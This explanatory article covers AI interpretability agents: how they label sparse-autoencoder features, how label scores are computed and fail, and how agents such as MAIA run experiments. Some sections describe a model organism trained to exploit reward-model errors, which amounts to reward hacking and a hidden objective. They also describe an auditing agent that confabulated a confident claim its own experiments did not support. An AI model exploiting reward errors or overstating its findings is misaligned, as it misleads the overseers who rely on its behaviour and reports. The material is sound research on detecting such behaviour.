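# AI Agents That Form and Test Hypotheses About the Internals of Other Models

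## What interpretability agents do and what kinds of claim they make

An interpretability agent is a language model with software tools that designs and runs its own experiments on the internals of another neural network, called the target model. The agent proposes an explanation for some part of the target model, tests it, revises the explanation if the result contradicts it, and finally writes a report. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain, in terms people can understand, how a network turns input into output. A related kind of agent, the auditing agent, looks for a hidden behaviour or goal in a target model, sometimes by examining its internals and sometimes only by chatting with it.

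Researchers build these agents mainly to save labour. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (MIT CSAIL, 2024) describes what a person otherwise has to do to answer one question about a model: make the question precise, form hypotheses, build datasets to test them, then refine and repeat. This is slow even for well-known models. An agent helps only if its conclusions are sound, and different kinds of conclusion need different evidence. Many problems arise when evidence for one kind is used to support another.

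### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's working state for that token is a long list of numbers, called its activations. These numbers carry rich information about the computation, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that people can't understand them in raw form.

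Most single units, or neurons, do not have one clear role, such as responding only to pictures of clowns. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so each feature is a pattern across many neurons, and looking at one neuron at a time does not recover it. Researchers call encoding features this way superposition. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and no single label fits it.

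A feature, for practical purposes, is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as one thing to explain. The common way to get features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) writes it as two steps. An activation vector $h$ with $D$ numbers goes through an encoder, which produces a code $z$ with $K$ numbers, where $K$ is much larger than $D$. A decoder then rebuilds the original:

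$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Training pushes $\hat{h}$ to be close to $h$ while keeping almost all entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ represents one feature, and its value is how active that feature is on the current token. The matching column of $W_d$ is the feature's direction, which researchers add or remove to intervene on the model.

The training objective rewards faithful reconstruction and few active entries, but it doesn't give any feature a meaning. The result is a direction for each feature and a record of the places in a text corpus where the feature was active, and somebody has to look at those places and guess what the feature means. Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports that SAEs yield hundreds of thousands of features per layer, and Anthropic reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to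 millions of feature activations to interpret.

### One-shot labels and the agent loop

One-shot labelling is a low-compute way to describe what a feature responds to. A program collects a fixed set of passages on which the feature was active, gives them to a language model, and prompts it for a short description of what they have in common. That description is the feature's label. The labelling model sees only these passages and cannot obtain others.

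A set of positive examples usually fits many labels. In one case from Parkhamchuk and Payne, the examples suggested a feature about video. Their agent tested a narrower hypothesis by writing sentences that mentioned video but should leave the feature inactive, such as sentences about music videos. The results suggested that the feature actually responds to recorded evidence. More passages from the top of the activation list would not have settled this. The agent could also write new passages that should activate the feature, matched pairs of sentences that differ in one element, and adversarial sentences meant to break its current hypothesis.

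Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, set out the loop in its plainest form. Their agent explains the role of individual components, such as attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens), in a specific task. In each round it does the following:

1. It analyses the results of the previous round's experiments.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
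3. It chooses the next experiments, giving the tool calls, their inputs and a reason for each.

An outside program then executes the calls and returns the outputs, and the next round begins. The run ends when the agent states a final hypothesis without asking for more experiments. On average, the agent used 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

The loop lets an agent choose counterexamples, run interventions, and change course when results contradict its hypothesis. Early evidence on whether this improves the final answers is discouraging. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent did about as well as a baseline that received the same types of experimental output in a single pass, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found much the same for feature labels.

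### From automatic labels to auditing agents

Early systems labelled components automatically. In 2022 MILAN, a captioning model trained on human annotations, turned visualisations of a feature into text. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, and Bricken and colleagues used Claude in a similar way. MIT CSAIL, whose researchers had built MILAN, came to see such systems as tools for one-shot hypothesis generation, with low precision and a limited view of the inputs. The group had already tried a language model that probes a system interactively in 2023, and in 2024 it released MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on vision models. In 2025 researchers began to investigate whole models rather than single components. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how human teams searched a model for a goal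 that other researchers had planted, and in July of that year Anthropic gave agents the same task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts even some systems that study only behaviour as interpretability agents, on the grounds that an explanation can be valuable if it predicts what the model will do in new cases.

### The tools

An agent with black-box access can only send inputs to the target model and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets it read or change the internals. Some white-box tools, such as the logit lens, only read. The logit lens applies the model's last step early to an activation vector $h$ from the middle of the model, as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$, where $\mathrm{LN}$ is a rescaling step and $W_U$ converts activations into scores for each token in the vocabulary. The result shows which next tokens the vector already makes likely.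 EleutherAI, an open research group, applies the same idea to a feature's direction to find the tokens the feature promotes.

The other tools intervene on the model's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength, and the experimenter observes how the output changes. Ablation removes a direction instead. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

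### Four kinds of claim about one feature

In an example Anthropic gave of its 2025 auditing agent, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the target model recommends bottled water too often, then tested this and confirmed it. The target was a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can try out detection methods on it. Marks and colleagues had made this one for their audit by training it on invented documents about errors in reward models (the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training), and then training it to exploit those errors. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to travel answers that urge the reader to stick to bottled water, even where the tap water is safe.

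An agent that finds a feature that is most active on passages about bottled water might make any of four claims.

An activation claim states which inputs make a feature active, such as "this feature is active on text that recommends bottled water". EleutherAI treats such a label as a classifier, which should pick out most of the text that activates the feature and little of the text that does not. To support the claim, the agent needs passages that nearly match, such as advice about tap water, a description of a sports bottle, or travel tips that never mention drinks. It also needs passages that activate the feature weakly, because Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the most strongly activating passages often look clean, while the lower range, which holds more than 98% of all activations, looks different and much noisier.

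A causal claim is that changing a feature changes the output in a given way, for example that turning the feature down makes the model stop recommending bottled water. No amount of activation evidence can establish this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in one model that both responded to the colour green, with similar top passages and similar favoured tokens. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from green to red. Inhibiting the other did nothing, and that feature turned out to matter for the hexadecimal colour code of green instead. Tools that read activations have the same limit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that such tools nearly always described both the suspected cause and the behaviour but almost never stated the causal link between them.

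The agent therefore has to intervene and interpret the result carefully. Very strong steering reduces the output to gibberish, so a change at high strength may mean only that the model broke. Marks and colleagues also found that features plainly related to the planted biases sometimes had a strong effect with the wrong sign, pushing against the biased text, and they could not explain why.

A causal claim about a feature need not include a claim about what activates it. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the next token than by what activates them, and Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of the features they examined in this class. *From Input to Output* (2026) similarly divides automatic methods into input-side methods, which study the activating text, and output-side methods, which study the effect on what the model writes. An agent may need either kind of method or both.

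A behaviour claim states what the model does under given conditions, such as "asked about travel, this model urges bottled water even where the tap water is safe". Steering cannot establish such a claim, because steering alters the model and the claim is about the unaltered one. The evidence is a rate, which Marks and colleagues calculate by dividing the number of responses that show a bias by the number in which it could have appeared. That rate needs a baseline, since an ordinary assistant will also recommend bottled water now and then. Across the biases that training had reinforced, the unmodified Claude 3.5 Haiku showed them 23% of the time and the finished model organism 37% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 37% would badly overstate how much the training had changed. A behaviour claim can also be made without identifying a feature. In another published run, an Anthropic agent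 with no SAE tool used chat and searches of the training data to list 139 behaviours, including the promotion of bottled water.

An objective claim is a statement about the model's goal that explains many behaviours and predicts new ones. Here, the claim would be that the model promotes bottled water because it does whatever it has learned that reward models score highly. Marks and colleagues count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from training. They note that another model could show all 52 planted behaviours for a different reason. Bottled water is especially weak evidence of a goal because it was one of the 47 behaviours that training reinforced directly, so a habit would explain it equally well.

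Showing that a model has a goal rather than a set of habits takes evidence of behaviour that nobody trained. Marks and colleagues held back five of the 52 biases, which the model had read about but which its later training never rewarded. The model showed these 45% of the time, against 17% for the unmodified model. The researchers also put news reports of new biases into the prompt, and the model adopted those attributed to reward models more readily than those attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians. If an agent has only found one feature, steered it, and counted mentions of bottles of water, its claim about the model's objective is still a guess.

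### Confabulation and honest error

Guesses are a normal part of the loop, and many will be wrong. A wrong guess is honest if the agent treats it as a guess, or if the evidence favoured it until later evidence overturned it. A confabulation is a confident claim that the agent's own experiments do not support. It can still be true, as when an agent presents a finding it remembers from a published paper as the result of its own tests.

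The Anthropic run that listed 139 behaviours has an example of each. At turn 30, the agent hypothesised that the model had a commercial bias from reward-model training. The commercial part was wrong, but it was a reasonable inference because the model kept promoting bottled water and savings accounts. The agent dropped that part around turn 130, after it searched the training data and found the invented study of reward models. Its conclusion was then close to correct. Over the next 650 turns, however, the agent expanded it into a claim, at 95% confidence, that the model had trained on coordinated fabricated content across virtually all areas of knowledge, including separate material on subjects such as beekeeping and coin collecting.

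The main argument was that the odd behaviours also appeared in those subjects, which no study of reward models would cover. But while some of the planted biases are limited to one subject, such as travel or law, others can appear in an answer about anything. One of these makes the model give the atomic number of any chemical element it mentions, relevant or not, so the invented study alone would produce an atomic number in an answer about beekeeping. The agent's observation was probably accurate, but it could not distinguish between the two explanations, and the summary of the run still lists systematically separating real from fabricated content among the experiments left to do.

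## Labelling a feature from the inputs that activate it

One-shot labelling is usually the first step in a pipeline that also tests the label. A language model called the explainer writes a label from the activating passages. Another model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and the accuracy of those predictions is the label's score. The pipeline stops there even if the score is poor, whereas interpretability agents go on to revise the label.

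Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of this pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of the features were never active in this sample and 30% were active no more than 200 times, so there was little or nothing to describe for many features. For each feature they labelled, they gave the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. The prompt includes a solved example that marks the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" and labels them as common idioms with a positive sentiment. A million labels made this way cost about $200.

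### Scoring a label by simulation

Most of the difficulty in labelling a feature lies in checking whether the label is good. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called simulation scoring, which later researchers adopted for SAE features. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

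Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes, describe the procedure. The team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a label. A separate copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then read only the label and a test passage, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $\hat a_t$, over all tokens $t$ in the test passages:

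$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random passages might contain no activation. The team often used a "top-and-random" test set, which mixes passages that activate the neuron very strongly with random ones.

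Bills and colleagues also defined a stricter measure, the ablation score. Here the experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how far the model's predictions move:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activation, $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation, and JSD (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures the distance between two sets of predictions. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than the average activation. This score took a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

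According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the team labelled all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores also fell sharply as the target model grew, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This drop is a bad sign for a method that people want to use on the largest models.

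Part of the problem was the choice to explain neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average on top-and-random passages, while directions the team had optimised to be easy to explain scored 0.718. Paulo and colleagues later found that SAE features also did better than neurons in their tests.

### What a high simulation score leaves out

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the text that fits the label and on no other text. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge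 whether the label covered it. Two rates follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that activate the neuron}}$$

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored 0. So about a third of the text that fitted a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a class on Wednesday, inactive in one about shopping on Thursday, and active in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test counts any activation above zero, which probably makes recall lower than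 it would be with a higher threshold.

To explain how such labels got high simulation scores, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of the cases it names, but the simulator's mistake shows only if "2001" appears in the test. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", five random passages will include one about 0.5% of the time, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the correlation between the simulation score and F1 was −0.1. This is partly because all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate, but it still means the score was no help in choosing among the best labels.

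### Detection, fuzzing and surprisal

Simulation is also slow and expensive. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that token-by-token simulation would cost $18,700 for 100,000 features, while their alternatives cost under $700. They argue that a label should work as a classifier and that a scorer does not need to predict exact activations, because an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere and most of the variation is between active and inactive.

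In detection scoring, the scorer reads the label and a shuffled mix of passages, five at a time, and answers yes or no for each one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, turn the answers into an F1 score. If TP is the number of activating passages that the scorer accepts, FP the number of inactive passages that it accepts, and FN the number of activating passages that it rejects, then

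$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision here is the share of accepted passages that activate the feature, so it depends on which inactive passages are included. The term has a different meaning in Huang and colleagues' test.

Fuzzing scoring works on tokens. Each passage has marks around some of its tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are instances of what the label describes. In some passages the marks are on the tokens that activated the feature, and in others they are on the wrong tokens. A common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct passages that the scorer accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects:

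$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{correct}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{incorrect}]\right)$$

Surprisal scoring asks no questions. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to a passage $x$ when the label $z$ comes before it, and compares this with the probability after a dummy label $\tilde z$ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

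A good label should make activating passages easier to predict and help less with inactive ones. The score is the AUROC of $V$, the probability that a random activating passage has a higher $V$ than a random inactive one, so chance is 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and surprisal (0.34). A label can do well on one score and badly on another. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, in a formal tone, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs are very common and the label did not say which sentences containing them activate the feature.

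### The choice of negatives

A label's score can depend heavily on the test's inactive passages, called negatives. Suppose a feature has the label "text that recommends bottled water", and the test has ten activating passages and ten negatives. The scorer accepts eight of the activating passages, so recall is 0.8. If the negatives are random passages, about tax law or football for example, the scorer rejects them all, so precision is 8/8 = 1 and F1 is 0.89. If they are instead near misses, such as advice about tap water, an advert for a steel bottle and a packing list for hikers, the scorer might wrongly accept four of them. Precision would then drop to 8/12 = 0.67 and F1 to 0.73, with the same feature, label and scorer.

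Tests with random negatives also miss errors that are rare per passage but numerous across a corpus. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, and the scorer accepts 80% of those and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. A test with ten random negatives would show no false alarms about nine times out of ten. But over the whole corpus, the scorer would accept about 12 wrong passages for every right one.

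Paulo and colleagues point out that the random negatives in their own method cannot show whether a feature is active on a word everywhere or only in one context, because a random passage is unlikely to contain that word. They suggested finding counterexamples through other features with similar decoder directions, and more recent tests do this. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 random negatives per feature and up to 50 harder ones, on which a feature with a similar decoder direction is active, and gives separate scores for the two sets.

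*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) is about labels that several features share. It proposes discrimination scoring. A program finds the features most often active on the same text as feature $f$, and a judge model compares a passage for $f$ with a passage for one of these neighbours. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge finds that the label fits the passage for $f$ better. Another fix, which takes less computation, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that have the same label. In one published set of labels, this would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. That seems too harsh as a measure of accuracy, since the label may be true of all 101 features, but the label doesn't help someone find a particular one of them.

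### Why labels are wrong

Labels often go wrong because the explainer receives only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top passages were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label based on that meaning scored 0.74 on detection. When they sampled passages from the whole range of activation, the examples also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the new label scored 0.93. Across several hundred features, labels based on top passages alone scored worse on average. A test that uses only top passages would not reveal this, since the narrow label fits those well.

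Wider sampling can also make a label worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label based on the top passages scored 0.89. The label based on the wider sample vaguely described words near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54, barely above chance. The more weakly activating passages had obscured a pattern that was clear in the top ones.

Many labels are too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and scores. One feature was labelled as English negative contractions with "n't", but it was active on "can't" and inactive on "won't" and "don't". A label can also describe the topic of the passages and miss the property that activates the feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a feature that responded mainly to informal French but had a one-shot label about knowledge of technology and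 troubleshooting.

Vague wording makes such errors harder to catch. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues. One label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might or might not include pasta, so a lenient scorer will accept passages that a stricter one rejects. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language for labels. These labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, and more concise and consistent.

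No single label is right for a polysemantic feature, but the pipeline produces one anyway. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues used tells the explainer not to list several possible interpretations. *FADE* (2025) separates this problem from others by scoring a label on several measures. One of them, purity, is high only if the feature activates strongly on the labelled concept and nothing else. In one of its examples, the label correctly describes the feature's main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds to other things.

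It is hard to say how common polysemantic features are, because the estimates often come from the same kind of pipeline. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an SAE on a small add-on that improves a model's reasoning, then had a language model label and grade the SAE's features. The language model rated 62% of the features as cleanly about one thing. But it saw only the top 64 passages for each feature, so it could not have noticed other meanings that appear only at lower activations. The researchers suspect that such labels often miss a feature's true role.

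Finally, a label of this kind describes the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which would get the same label whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps to count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection.

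Huang and colleagues tested whether such labels can be used to find the neurons that matter for a task. In one task, the model completes a sentence by giving the length of a 2-mile trail in kilometres. The researchers replaced the activations of neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept, such as numbers, with those from a different input. If the labels had picked out the right neurons, the answer should have changed to match the other input. On most tasks, these neurons did no better than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs had much larger effects.

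### Label quality in recent work

Better explainers have not removed these problems. Han and colleagues compared their agent with one-shot labels that GPT-5 wrote from Neuronpedia's top passages. They measured how often new text written to fit a label activated the feature. They tested four layers in each of three models, and the one-shot labels succeeded between 9% and 75% of the time, with rates below 40% in ten of the twelve layers. Each layer's figure covers only ten features, so the individual figures are rough. The same labels did better at predicting activations on existing text, with accuracies between 0.52 and 0.70.

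*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows the same gap. It includes eight features whose labels scored over 0.9 even though none of the text written to fit those labels activated the feature. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, because the new passages began with the text that should have activated the feature.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that, in the author's judgement, 92% of the labels it checked at least partly described their feature's top passages, which the explainer had seen. The labels were much less reliable on other inputs. For example, some features were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the labelled concept.

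The scores can also be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, so 1 is perfect and a value near 0 means a feature's score is mostly noise. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, reliability for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and for simulation it was slightly below zero in both. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. Average scores over many features stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages hides the problem.

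Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing scores changed a lot even when the researchers only reworded the label, with a reliability of about 0.25, compared with more than 0.8 for detection. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings, although the comparison with human ratings covered only 81 labels and used a different model. For an agent, one high score on one feature is weak evidence, and scoring the label again on new passages takes little compute.

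A high score also doesn't show that the target model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs get similar label scores whether they are trained on transformers with random parameters or on trained transformers. One possible reason is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input, so a feature can correspond to a word or a type of text without any learned computation. The scores can still help detect a meaningless SAE, since the detection score fell to 0.54 when Paulo and colleagues left the SAE itself untrained.

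Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some tests of a feature's label can be passed without reading the label. For its fuzzing tests, Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always the peak and nearly always marked. In the negative examples, the ninth token is almost never marked. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked got a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 GPT-2 small features, while the language models that read the labels got 0.838.

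Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the marks in the negatives were at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly ahead. But a rule that only counts the marks, whatever their positions, scored 0.969. The simulation test from Bills and colleagues has a similar flaw, because its data files list the top-activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five passages and none in the others scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

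Chen found little sign that the language models use these cues. In the few fuzzing items where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. The labels also carry information. On passages cut at random positions, which removes the cue, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Scoring with shuffled labels takes one extra run and shows how much of a score depends on the label.

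## Letting an agent run experiments to correct the label

An interpretability agent uses a label's wrong predictions to write new inputs and revise the label. Whether this helps is hard to measure on a real feature because nobody knows the correct label, so the MIT group that built MAIA began with functions it had written itself.

### Functions with known behaviour

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a set of over 2,000 small functions and introduced a system to describe them, called an automated interpretability agent. The agent chooses inputs and reads the function's outputs, without access to its code. It then has to describe the function in words and, for functions on numbers and strings, write code that does the same thing.

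The set has 1,000 functions on numbers, such as $ax + b$, and 1,000 on strings, such as one that reverses a word and then replaces a letter. The rest imitate parts of a neural network. To make these, the researchers instructed Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to follow a hidden rule. Some rules score how strongly a word relates to a concept. If the concept is plants and botany, "garden" should get a high value and "car" a low one. Vicuna followed these rules fairly well, giving an average of 0.85 to words that people had chosen for the concept and 0.08 to words chosen for other concepts. Sixty functions respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. Other functions return facts, such as the capital of a country, and some of these have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

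A program grades the code by running it. For a function $f$ on numbers, the agent's version $g$ passes if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^2\right]} < 0.1$$

over inputs from −128 to 128. For descriptions in words, a language model reads the description and three input-output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the pair that fits. Schwettmann and colleagues repeat this with ten sets of three pairs per function.

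The best agent did better than methods that only describe a fixed set of examples, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to get the overall behaviour right and miss local details. For example, some of the numeric functions return random values on an interval 5 to 20 units wide. An agent that tests ten random numbers between −100 and 100 will miss a 5-unit interval about 78% of the time and a 20-unit interval about 35% of the time. The code is also graded leniently. If the function is $|x|$, code that ignores a 20-unit interval still passes, although the benchmark separately requires the interval's endpoints.

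The agents ran on language models from 2023, and current models would probably fail less often. But a better model still has to guess which inputs to test. An agent that asks for the capitals of Japan, Mexico and France learns nothing about an exception for South America. One that happens to ask about Peru gets "undefined" and has a reason to try Chile and Brazil.

### MAIA

MAIA investigates neurons in vision models. It runs on GPT-4V, a model from OpenAI that accepts images as well as text, and it works by writing short Python programs. When a program passes an image to the neuron, it gets back the activation and a copy of the image that highlights the region responsible. MIT CSAIL also gave it tools that can:

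- retrieve the 15 images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, that activate the neuron most strongly
- generate new images from a text prompt
- edit an image according to a written instruction
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe a set of images or say what they have in common

The fresh copy doesn't know MAIA's hypotheses, so it is less likely to see what MAIA expects to see.

MAIA often starts with the ImageNet images. It writes several hypotheses about what they share, then generates images to test them. In one published example, it tested a bow tie on a pet and on a child to find out whether the neuron responds to the same object in different settings. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse. Such edits work like matched sentences, since ideally only one element changes. After each experiment, MAIA updates its hypotheses, and when it is confident in one, it writes a description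 and a short label.

MIT CSAIL describes an investigation in which MAIA generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more strongly than the ImageNet images had. MAIA then stopped and gave the neuron a label specific to that image, without testing any others. MIT CSAIL calls this confirmation bias. MAIA's instructions may encourage it, because the agent is supposed to update its hypotheses only if an experiment produces higher activations than the previous ones. Low activation on an image that fits a hypothesis is evidence against that hypothesis, but an agent that follows this instruction literally will ignore it.

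The image tools also cause errors. The editing model sometimes fails to make the edit MAIA specifies, especially when the edit is to remove something. If the bow tie is still there after the edit, the activation will stay high and MAIA may conclude that the bow tie doesn't matter. The researchers therefore instructed MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them, for example by putting a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. MIT CSAIL also got better labels by switching to a stronger image generator, DALL-E 3.

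#### Scores against known answers

To test MAIA where the correct label is known, MIT CSAIL built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector. Each returns the detector's confidence that a concept is in the image. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog when there is also a leash. The detector only works for things that are easy to name, so it can't imitate a neuron that detects edges or one that responds to the spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle wheels.

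Human judges chose which of two descriptions better matched the true label. They preferred MAIA's description to one from MILAN, the group's earlier one-shot system, 73% of the time. Human experts also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time, and the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time.

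MIT CSAIL interprets the 53% as a slight preference for MAIA, with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. That margin looks far too small. A quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, so ten judges per neuron would give about 210 judgements and a margin of roughly 7 points. The result is consistent with no difference between MAIA and the experts, or with a moderate preference for either.

#### Scores on real neurons

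MIT CSAIL also ran MAIA on 300 real neurons, 100 from each of three vision models. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of them, usually in about seven rounds of experiments but in up to 39 for the hardest. These neurons had no true labels to compare with, so GPT-4 wrote image prompts that fitted each label and neutral prompts that didn't, and the MIT team measured how strongly the resulting images activated the neuron.

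In ResNet-152, an image classifier, images that fitted the labels had an average activation of 2.99 for MILAN's labels, 3.50 for MAIA's and 4.15 for the experts'. Neutral images averaged about 1.4 for all three. In the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the averages for images that fitted the labels were 2.79 for MILAN, 3.41 for MAIA and 3.29 for the experts. The neutral prompts, such as a red bus for a label about intricate masks, were easy to tell apart from the others, so this test would rarely catch a label that is slightly too broad.

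Almost all of MAIA's advantage in ResNet-152 came from the last group of layers, where its labels scored 7.10 and MILAN's scored 5.41. In the four earlier groups, the two systems were never more than 0.05 apart. In the first group in CLIP, images that fitted MAIA's labels scored 2.10 and neutral ones 2.07, so the labels predicted almost nothing, and the experts did no better. Neurons in early layers often respond to simple visual patterns that are hard to put into words, and more experiments may not make them easier to describe.

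For the third model, DINO, MIT CSAIL's overall average for the experts doesn't match its figures for each layer. It reports overall averages of 1.93 for MAIA and 1.97 for the experts, which suggests that they were equally good. Weighting the layers by their number of neurons also gives 1.93 for MAIA, but about 2.75 for the experts.

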